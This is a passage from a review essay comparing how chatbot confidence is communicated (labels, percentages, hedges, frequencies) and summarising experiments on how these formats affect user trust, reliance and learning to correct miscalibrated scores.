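Duan and colleagues present the fitted values as probabilities, which is doubtful. As probabilities, they would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote "likely". Every value in their comparison is also a multiple of 1/31, from 0 for "likely" to 1 for "absolutely certain". Ranking 32 expressions and spacing the ranks evenly would produce exactly this pattern. If that is what happened, only the order of the expressions is informative, not the distances between them. The order is itself strange, since "I think" ranks above "almost certain", but the fitting used only 300 questions, so the positions of rarely used expressions are uncertain.

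The AUROC results don't depend on the values being probabilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, scoring GPT-4o's expressions of confidence by how people read them on average gave an AUROC of 0.41, so wrong answers tended to have more confident wording than right ones. Values fitted to the model's own record raised the AUROC to around 0.6, which is still low. Designers who want a trustworthy label would do better to compute a calibrated score and use ordinary software to turn it into a word.

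### The case for labels, and labels with numbers

Labels have advantages that the loss calculation leaves out. A parent with a feverish child can act on "low" without working out what 35% implies. Tao and colleagues also argue that scores from 0 to 100 are an unnatural way to communicate, and that people are used to hedges such as "probably". If nearly all users face similar costs, a designer can choose cut-points that suit those costs, so users don't have to do the calculation themselves.

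Organisations also use words to avoid false precision. Wintle and colleagues quote the worry that numbers create an "illusion of rigor". That worry is fair for chatbots, because a score based on 20 sampled answers can have a standard error of 8 points, and "85%" looks more exact than that. But rounding the number, or showing a range such as 75 to 95%, solves the problem without replacing the number with a word. People who resist numbers can also get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" after its probability words between 2004 and 2011, which its members objected to at first but later became used to.

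Wintle's results don't support another argument for labels, that they help people who are bad with numbers. Among the volunteers who had access to the official ranges, those with better numerical skills read the words more as intended, with a correlation of 0.25. The NATO experiment found a similar link. But in both experiments, people had to translate words into numbers, which is itself a numerical task. The results don't show whether people with weaker numerical skills would make better decisions with a label or a percentage.

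Collins and Mandel cite several studies in which people who receive probabilities usually prefer numbers, while those who provide them prefer words. Industry guidance leaves designers some freedom to choose between the two. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews the guidelines that Microsoft, Google and Apple publish for AI products. The paper's own principle, which either a label or a number could satisfy, is that a system must communicate its limitations, such as when a recommendation is uncertain or based on incomplete data.

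Designers can also combine a label with a number, as in "high (70–100%)" or "high (97%)". The first defines the label, while the second gives the score for this particular answer. The definition would help a parent who had guessed that "high" meant 60%, but answers scored at 75% and 97% would still look the same to her, so she would still lose 14 points per answer instead of 9. She might also mistake the range for a margin of error around this answer. Wintle and colleagues got good results by putting definitions of this kind in brackets, so their experiment shows that numbers clarify a word, but not that users benefit from the exact score.

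"High (97%)" gives the parent the information she needs to reach the lower loss. But in the NATO experiment, the word did not improve people's understanding of the probability once they had the numbers, and it may still sound like a recommendation. For the dangerous medicine, "high (75%)" would encourage her to give a dose she should reject, because 75% is below her threshold of 83%.

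## Labels and numbers compared in experiments

An exact score lets the parent make better decisions than the word "high" alone, as long as she uses the number well. Experiments can test whether people do. The third part of *When Should I Trust This?*, by Warren and colleagues, compares labels and percentages directly and on a large scale. Four of the six authors list Meta as an employer or as the place where they did the work. Warren and colleagues asked participants only for ratings. Most other experiments compare one kind of indicator with none, but several of them measured what people did.

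### First impressions of a chatbot's answer

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults, all of whom used AI at least once a month, one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers were daily watering for the plant, an acceleration of 8 m/s² instead of 2, and a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100.

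One group saw the answer with no indicator. The others saw one of five additions:

- a small label under the answer, for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons plus a phrase in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources give the same instructions

The researchers assigned high or low confidence at random, whether or not the answer was right. Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

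People initially trusted the chatbot most when it showed labels and least when it showed percentages, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. If trust is roughly normally distributed, a random person who saw the label would trust the chatbot more than a random person who saw the percentage about 54% of the time. Trust with labels or percentages did not differ significantly from trust with no indicator. People also trusted the chatbot slightly more with source icons than with percentages.

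The graphic design may matter more than the wording. The bubble had the same content as the label, yet people who saw it had a less favourable impression of the chatbot, again by 0.13 standard deviations. The trust ratings also pool people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. Percentages may have earned less trust partly because readers who see "30%" learn that the answer is probably wrong, while those who see "low" might imagine 50% or 60%.

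High confidence raised the average rating of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, on a scale where 3 means "partially accurate" and 4 means "mostly accurate". The effect did not differ significantly between formats. People responded weakly, particularly to the percentages. If they had read 30% as the chance that the answer was right, their ratings should have been much lower.

Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. This difference, which reflects their own ability to spot errors, was about as large as the effect of the randomly assigned indicator. The errors included a dose of labetalol five times as high as a safe one and bad advice about a plant.

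People rated medical answers as less accurate (3.60) than answers about gardening (3.73) or mathematics (3.75). Warren and colleagues write that confidence indicators also seemed to have weaker effects on medical questions. But for accuracy ratings, the effect of high confidence did not differ significantly between topics. All the medical answers also advised consulting a healthcare professional, which might have made people more cautious whatever indicator they saw.

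### Ratings after participants learned the truth

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between formats were no longer statistically significant. Trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher after right answers than after wrong ones. Willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.6 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.8 after a wrong one.

Some of this contrast comes from the procedure. The second set of questions began with a reminder of whether the answer was correct, and participants had no other experience of the chatbot. A user who has had 50 good answers would probably react less strongly to one bad one. The disappearance of the format effect is also less striking because the effect was tiny to begin with.

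Trust fell more after confident errors than after unconfident ones. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Across both kinds of answer, trust fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 for people who had seen low confidence. The effect of confidence was larger when the answer was wrong. If the groups were about equal in size, the published test statistics imply that trust fell roughly 0.2 points more after a confident error than after an unconfident one.

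That is a small addition to a fall of 1.42, and part of it may arise because people who saw high confidence seem to have trusted the chatbot more at first, so their trust had further to fall. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because a higher start should also have reduced the gain in trust after right answers by the same amount, and the gain shrank by less.

Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, because high confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence in a right one. But that comparison mixes the effect of confidence with the much larger effect of the answer being wrong. Understated confidence would also give users less reason to follow good advice, an effect the experiment did not measure.

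### Trust ratings and good decisions

The higher trust in labels is not evidence that labels help people. Trust is well calibrated only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones, by an amount that fits the evidence. The trust rating for labels averages right and wrong answers together, so a designer who chose labels because of it might raise trust in the wrong 500 mg dose of labetalol as well as in the right 100 mg dose.

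The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so no format in this experiment could have improved people's judgement by much. This design is a good way to isolate how strongly an indicator influences people, but it can't show how much they would benefit from an indicator that usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment also didn't test the main advantage of percentages, which is that they can make finer distinctions than labels. It used only two scores, 85% and 30%, which separated the answers no more finely than "high" and "low" did. A parent deciding about a dangerous medicine might need to distinguish 75% from 97%, which are both "high", but participants never faced such a choice. There was also no "medium" label, although users might most need help deciding whether to check an answer when confidence is medium.

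Participants also rated a screenshot of someone else's conversation rather than making a decision themselves, such as whether to give a dose or call a pharmacist. Warren and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the effects were small. Participants saw a confidence indicator only once, so they could not learn how often advice marked "high" or "85%" was right.

### What people say they want

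In March 2025, before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some found a percentage vague unless they knew how the system had calculated it. Several thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a complex or consequential one. One 17-year-old said he wouldn't settle for high confidence about his own health and would want 100%.

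The interviewees disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their minds during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. "So I wouldn't need to do that," she said. A parent who read 85% this way would have no reason to call the pharmacist, even for a medicine where the call is worthwhile.

Other interviewees used confidence more as the theory recommends. One said it could help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". They also expected to forgive a wrong answer marked as low confidence but to react badly to a confident error. One interviewee predicted that he probably wouldn't use AI again after a confident error. The experiment later confirmed the direction of these predictions, but not their strength.

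The interviewees' preference for percentages is compatible with the experiment, in which percentages earned the least trust. People can prefer an indicator because it makes them more sceptical. The interviewees also saw the formats side by side and could compare their level of detail, while each participant in the experiment saw only one. Eight young people are also too few to show what most users prefer.

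A May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults had a broader sample, though it was again limited to people who used AI at least monthly. Of the respondents, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. They might use ratings more if these appeared automatically, but the survey suggests that they would rather have evidence they can inspect. Many interviewees said the same, though some admitted that they would skip the sources when in a hurry.

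### Scores and switching to the AI's answer

An early experiment showed that confidence scores can change what people do from case to case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in old American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions and could then switch to the AI's prediction. They gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

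Half the participants saw a message that the AI's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people, with N rounded from a well-calibrated confidence score. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band between 50% and 100%. Without the message, participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at all confidence levels. With the message, they switched much more often when the score was above 80%, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 60%.

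However, the final predictions were no more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75% of the time, and the AI was more accurate in every band. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right, so whoever is more accurate overall must be right in more than half of the disagreements. As a group, participants would have done better to switch every time, even at a score of 55%, so keeping their own answers at low scores couldn't help. Switching at high scores did help, but participants seldom disagreed with the AI on those easy cases, and the gain was too small to detect.

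Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other participants how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. Unlike the score, this explanation did not make them more selective about when to switch. The group was very small, but the result suggests that more information about a prediction doesn't necessarily help people judge how reliable it is.

### Four ways of presenting the same uncertainty

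Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that the effect of a score can depend on how it is worded. They asked 50 people without medical training to classify 15 images of skin marks as cancerous or benign, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right on 12. Participants saw the suggestion in one of four forms: with no confidence score, with the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, with a calibrated percentage, or with a calibrated frequency.

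For an image with a calibrated confidence of 72%, participants shown the frequency version read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. These participants switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher. Switching was unrelated to the AI's confidence among participants who saw either percentage or no score. However, participants who saw frequencies did not report understanding the AI's confidence any better than the others did.

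People may have responded more strongly to the frequency message because they understand frequencies better than percentages, or because its unusual wording exaggerated the differences between scores. If 100 images all had a 72% chance of being benign, the AI would call every one of them benign and be right about 72 times. The message instead multiplies the score by itself. A reader who compares the last number with 100 sees 51 for a score of 72% and would see 90 for a score of 95%, so the gap between the two images grows from 23 points to 39.

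None of the formats significantly reduced over-reliance. When participants had the right answer and the AI contradicted them with a wrong one, they switched in 44% of cases with no score, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. Each figure comes from only 18 to 24 cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

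The AI's scores weren't much help in these cases. The AI gave a raw confidence of 94% to its wrong answer on one melanoma, which 86% of participants had recognised as cancer on their own. A participant who followed the score closely would have been more likely to abandon a correct answer. Making people more responsive to confidence protects them from wrong advice only if confidence is usually lower when the AI is wrong.

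Frequencies also helped when participants and the AI had made the same mistake. Participants who saw no score became 13 points more confident in their answer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw the raw percentage became 10 points more confident, but those who saw the frequency became 2.5 points less confident. A parent who half-remembers the wrong dose might therefore be more likely to check it if the chatbot that repeats it also shows a frequency.

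Cao and colleagues tested only about a dozen people in each group, mostly young and well educated, so these findings need repeating. Calibration also changed the scores by only about 8 points on average. Finding no clear difference between the raw and calibrated percentages is therefore weak evidence against calibration.

### Hedges in the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw a fictional AI system's answers, which the researchers had based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. The answers were right for four of the eight questions. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Participants could click on the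 sources or search the internet.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, mostly because they looked things up. About 93% of their answers drew on an internet search, compared with 19% among people who saw the AI's unhedged answers.

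The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they did not indicate which answers to reject. They could still help by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong.

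Whether such a hedge helps depends on how often the AI is right. If its effects stayed the same for a more accurate system, adding it to answers at random would improve the user's accuracy only if the system was right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0)). For the impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a result from an AI that is right half the time may not apply to a more accurate one. Hedges would help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

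Hedges may also have made people more wary of answers without them. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, participants in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system in future. A company that chose its wording to maximise trust would therefore have rejected the version that led participants using the AI to answer most accurately.

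The type of question can also affect the result. Rejecting the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the opposite answer, whereas rejecting a wrong answer to a four-option question leaves three to choose from. In a later experiment with four-option questions, hedges did not improve performance, which tended to be slightly worse. The researchers suggest that hesitation can make an AI seem humble and therefore more persuasive.

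### Low, medium and high uncertainty

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee included the middle level that Warren and colleagues left out. They had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in its text. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the AI's accuracy was high or low.

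If this result holds generally, calibration and popularity conflict. An AI should express more uncertainty the more often it is wrong, but a designer who copied the most successful wording would make reliable and unreliable AIs alike sound moderately unsure, and users could no longer tell them apart. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced wording but put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

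The result may also be specific to the game. A player who hears a tentative suggestion can combine it with her own ideas, and a wrong guess does little harm. When the advice is about a child's medicine, "it could be 5 ml" may seem pleasantly modest but leave the parent unsure whether to give the dose. Medium uncertainty expressed in a sentence also differs from a "medium" label, which stands apart from the advice and prompts readers to compare it with "low" and "high".

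### Words, numbers and the value of an uncertain option

In a laboratory experiment outside AI, people valued uncertain options with medium to high probabilities less when they read the probability in words instead of numbers. The difference remained even among people who translated the words into the intended numbers, so misunderstanding can't fully explain it. The researchers attribute it to ambiguity, in that people dislike not knowing exactly what a phrase means, even if their best guess is right.

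This could matter to the parent near a decision threshold. Suppose "high" stands for 85%, and she guesses that figure correctly but treats the advice as only 80% likely to be right because she isn't sure of her guess. With the dangerous medicine and no pharmacist to call, her threshold is 83%, so she would reject a dose that she should give. With the mild medicine, the same discount wouldn't change her decision.

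This result may not conflict with the higher trust in labels that Warren and colleagues found, because the comparisons were different. The laboratory participants valued options whose probabilities were the same in both formats, but Warren and colleagues did not establish that their participants read "high" as 85% or "low" as 30%.

### Indicators that match the model's confidence

Experiments that assign confidence at random miss the main benefit a good indicator could have. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues instead adjusted the wording of a model's explanations to match its internal confidence. With the default explanations, people generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, as UC Irvine's summary of the work (2025) also notes. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more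 accurate.

Adjusting the wording brought people's confidence closer to the model's own and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is better evidence for showing confidence than a rise in trust would be, because it reflects whether people trust the right answers. The experiment compared only two kinds of wording, so it doesn't show whether a label or a percentage would have worked better.

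An indicator's effect also depends on which part of an answer it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues for individual tokens, for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Cues about relations did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They also reported relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty information.

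Checking less isn't bad in itself, because some answers are certain enough not to need it. But the participants who saw relation-level cues seem to have treated the AI's account of its own reliability as a substitute for outside evidence, much like the interviewee who thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. The first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested led people to search more. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

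### Why the findings differ

| Study | Design | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 adults, one screenshot each | Label, bubble, percentage, sources, sources with confidence language, nothing | Ratings of trust and accuracy | Initial trust highest for labels and lowest for percentages; no significant format effect on trust after the truth was known |
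| Zhang and colleagues | 72 people, 40 income predictions each | Score as "N times out of 10", or no score | Switching and accuracy | Switching followed the score; accuracy did not improve |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 people, 15 skin images each | No score, raw percentage, calibrated percentage, calibrated frequency | Switching and confidence | Switching followed confidence only with the frequency; no clear change in over-reliance |
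| Kim and colleagues | 404 people, eight medical questions each | First-person hedges, impersonal hedges, no hedges, no AI | Agreement and accuracy | First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues | 156 people playing a word game | Low, medium or high verbalised uncertainty | Trust, satisfaction and performance | Medium was best on all three |
| Laboratory study of uncertain options | Valuing options, without AI advice | Words or numbers | Value placed on each option | Lower with words at medium to high probabilities |
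| *What large language models know and what people think they know* | Multiple-choice and short-answer questions | Default wording, or wording matched to the model's confidence | Perceived accuracy | Matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Large experiment on decisions with AI | Cues for tokens, relations or the whole answer | Agreement, checking and confidence | Token cues raised agreement; relation cues reduced checking |

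The studies measured different things, and an indicator can do well on one measure and badly on another. First-person hedges made people more accurate and less willing to use the system. Scores in the income task made people more selective about when to switch but no more accurate. A trust rating based on a screenshot can't predict either result.

The AI's accuracy relative to the participants also varied. Kim and colleagues used an AI that was right half the time with people who could get 74% right without it, so making them doubt the AI more was likely to improve their accuracy. In the income task, the AI was better than the participants at every level of confidence, so extra doubt could only lower their accuracy. The same indicator could therefore raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in the other, even if people responded to it in the same way.

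Zhang and colleagues also gave participants feedback after every prediction, while Cao and colleagues gave none and found that participants did not respond to ordinary percentages. Feedback may explain that difference as well as the wording does, because Zhang's participants could learn what "8 times out of 10" meant by comparing it with their own experience.

Only Warren and colleagues put a confidence label and a percentage on the same AI answers, and they recorded no decisions. A direct test would give people advice with labels or scores at many levels of confidence, including 75% and 97%. Participants could follow the advice, reject it or pay to check it, and researchers would measure what those choices cost them.

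## How people respond to a miscalibrated score and learn to correct it

Chatbots' confidence scores are often too high, and an inflated score can lead a parent to skip a call she should make to the pharmacist. She could still use the score if she learned to correct it, for example by reading 97% as 80%. Several experiments have measured how much harm misleading confidence does and whether people learn to correct for it.

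### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

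The researchers called a label calibrated if it gave high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and the remaining five had medium confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

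The experiment counts every confident error as miscalibrated. This differs from the usual meaning of calibration, since even a well-calibrated system makes some confident errors. Every participant also saw both kinds of label from the same AI. The experiment therefore shows how much a misleading label can damage a single decision, but not how much people would gain if a designer recalibrated the whole system.

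Part of the 18-point gap may also be unrelated to the labels. Right advice can raise accuracy much more than wrong advice can, and the share of right advice must have differed between the group of eight puzzles and the group of seven. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so one group may have been harder, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

The misleading labels caused both over-reliance and under-reliance. To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked at cases where a participant started with the right answer and the AI contradicted it. They compared how often participants gave up the right answer with how often they kept it, on a scale where 1 means equally often. The result was 0.14 when the AI's wrong answer had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. Participants were therefore more likely to give up a right answer when the AI's confidence was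 high, but they still kept it in most cases.

The effect on under-reliance was larger. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, the matching figure for staying wrong was about 0.5 with a "high" label and about 6 with a "low" label. Most people therefore rejected the right answer when it had a "low" label, because they sensibly relied on a label that was misleading.

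Participants also rated the advice's usefulness from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a larger gap than the one between calibrated advice (2.21) and miscalibrated advice (2.09). A company seeking higher ratings would therefore have more reason to make its chatbot sound sure than to make its confidence accurate.

Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight, because the exaggeration would then offset their caution.

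### A score that is ten points off

Scores that are all somewhat too high are probably more common than labels that point the wrong way. In an online experiment, 126 people judged whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 10 photos and then judged 30 more, all without feedback.

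Participants found it hard to tell that a score was miscalibrated. Those who used the overconfident AI adopted more of its wrong answers, and those who used the underconfident AI passed up more of its right ones. In both groups, the advice improved accuracy less than it did with calibrated scores.

Feedback on the practice photos would not have revealed the problem. If an AI is right 70% of the time, its accuracy over 10 answers has a standard error of 14 points, so the user can't distinguish it from one that is right 80% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 84 answers.

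In a second experiment, 126 new participants read before the practice photos whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback on all 10 photos. Those with an overconfident AI adopted fewer of its wrong answers than participants who had not been warned, but they also switched to its answer on only 20% of the photos where it was right, down from 27% without the warning. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 8 points, which was not significantly different from the result without a warning. With a calibrated AI, the gain was 12.5 points.

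The ideal response to the warning was to subtract about 10 points from each score. Instead, people lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores. The wording may have encouraged this, because the warning gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

Participants with the underconfident AI read that it was more accurate than its scores suggested. This gave them a reason to follow it more often, but they didn't, and they trusted its answers less than people with the calibrated AI did. Their accuracy rose by only 7 points. Exaggeration can't explain this result, but participants may have taken "underconfident" to mean that the AI had a fault.

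A miscalibrated score can also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence. An overconfident chatbot could therefore make a parent surer of a dose she only half remembers, and so less likely to check it.

### Learning from feedback

People correct a miscalibrated score much better when they get plenty of feedback and the miscalibration is large. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each, which took about nine minutes. On each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour was most common and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. They earned a cent for each correct judgement.

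The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, whose scores were about equally informative. Someone who knew how to read the scores could have correctly judged, 97% of the time, whether the AI was right.

| Version of the AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
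|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants with the overconfident and underconfident AIs did as well as those with the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but 19% in the last ten trials. A user of System B would have to learn in the same way to treat its 90% as a warning.

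With reversed confidence, the AI was more likely to be right when its score was low. Participants at first did worse than chance because they trusted the high scores. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By that standard, 44% failed to learn the reversed scores, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The true figure for the reversed scores may be a little higher, since about one in eight people guessing at random would score above 60%.

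Reversed confidence occurs outside the laboratory. Duan and colleagues found it in GPT-4o's wording on school mathematics problems, but the reversal was weak, so it would be much harder to notice than the near-perfect one in this experiment.

### A model of how people read the score

Li and Steyvers describe each participant's reading of a score with two quantities, baseline trust and sensitivity. If the AI reports confidence c, the participant treats it as a probability v of being right:

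log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The expression log(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of the score, c. It is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers a person's reading of every score. Sensitivity, w, determines how much that reading changes when the score does. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes each score at face value, and someone with w = 0 ignores it.

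Before any feedback, participants had an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. For a score of 50%, the log-odds of v are 0.60, so they read it as about 65%. They read 90% as about 89%, because 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 = 2.1, and 10% as about 29%. New users therefore read low scores as higher than stated and high scores almost as stated. Participants varied widely around these averages, especially in sensitivity.

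After each trial, the participant compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, control how quickly the reading changes. Suppose a participant with the average starting values sees the overconfident AI report 90% and get the answer wrong. She had read the 90% as an 89% chance of being right, so the prediction error is −0.89. Her trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and her sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59, using that group's average learning rates for wrong answers (0.46 and 0.05). She will read the next 90% as about 82% and the next 50% as about 55%. If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been 0.11, and her reading of 90% would have risen to about 92%.

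Over 50 trials, average trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three groups without reversed scores. Trust and sensitivity together imply a threshold, the score at which a participant became more likely than not to call the AI right. This threshold started at about 30%. It rose to about 66% with the overconfident AI, where the ideal was 73%, and ended at about 29% with the underconfident AI, where the ideal was 27%. Participants with the underconfident AI had started close to the ideal threshold and mainly learned to apply it more firmly.

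Learning was still far from complete. In the standard version, the AI was right about 96% of the time when it reported 60%, so even the standard scores were miscalibrated. By the last trial, the average participant read 60% as about 80%. That was high enough to judge that the AI was probably right, but it might not be accurate enough for a parent deciding whether to skip a call. With the dangerous medicine, the parent would check at 80% but go ahead at 96%.

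The model also can't fully separate what people believed from how they answered. Participants only said "correct" or "wrong", and the model assumes that someone who thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right says "correct" 80% of the time. Someone with the same belief who always chose the more likely answer would appear to have much higher sensitivity. So "they read 50% as 65%" means that they accepted about 65% of answers with that score, and it is less certain that they had 65% in mind.

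In the reversed group, the people who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they trusted high scores less than low ones. The non-learners ended at 0.01. Li and Steyvers describe the non-learners as resistant to changing their initial reading, but people in both groups had started with positive sensitivity. On average, the non-learners stopped trusting high scores more than low ones but did not go on to trust them less.

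Li and Steyvers also found that, with the overconfident AI, trust changed faster after a wrong answer and sensitivity changed faster after a right one. The researchers conclude that people pay most attention to the most informative feedback. That is plausible for trust, because confident errors reveal that an AI is overconfident. The evidence is less clear for sensitivity, because the overconfident AI's wrong answers had scores around 50%, where the log-odds are close to zero, so these answers could hardly change sensitivity at any learning rate.

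### Why users may not learn as well outside the laboratory

A parent who asks a chatbot what dose to give for a fever rarely finds out whether the answer was right, because the fever may fall without the medicine or persist despite a correct dose. Participants in the city-photo study also got no feedback on their 30 main judgements, and they failed to correct a 10-point error even when they knew its direction.

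Mistakes are also less frequent in ordinary use than in experiments. In 50 trials with an AI that is wrong half the time, a participant sees about 25 errors to learn from. In 50 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, a user sees two or three. She would have to see hundreds of answers before she had a good idea of how often its high-scoring answers were right.

The experimental scores were also unusually easy to learn from. Right and wrong answers had almost completely separate ranges of scores, whereas scores from the chatbots in earlier sections often had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.8. A user misled by a weak signal can't easily tell whether she misread the scale or was unlucky.

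Li and Steyvers used a single task, so the correction their participants learned stayed right throughout. The right correction for a real chatbot can differ between trivia and medicine, and can change when the company replaces the model. But real users sometimes know the answer or can look it up, which gives them another way to learn. Participants in the study couldn't judge the dots for themselves.

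Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct the scores themselves, designers could put less effort into calibration, which can compete with accuracy and fairness. That seems like a bad choice for most chatbots, because a designer with a set of test questions can correct the scores once for everybody. Otherwise, each user has to learn the same correction and makes mistakes while learning it.

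### Trust after confident errors

Users may also meet a burst of errors from a system that is otherwise reliable. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then saw the result and won or lost that amount.

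For one group, the scores were a reasonable guide throughout to whether the AI was right. It was right 70% of the time, with scores of 45 to 85% on right answers and 20 to 55% on wrong ones. Another group saw the same kind of answers except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI was wrong every time with scores of 70 to 100%. That group bet 5 cents on average and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% for the first group.

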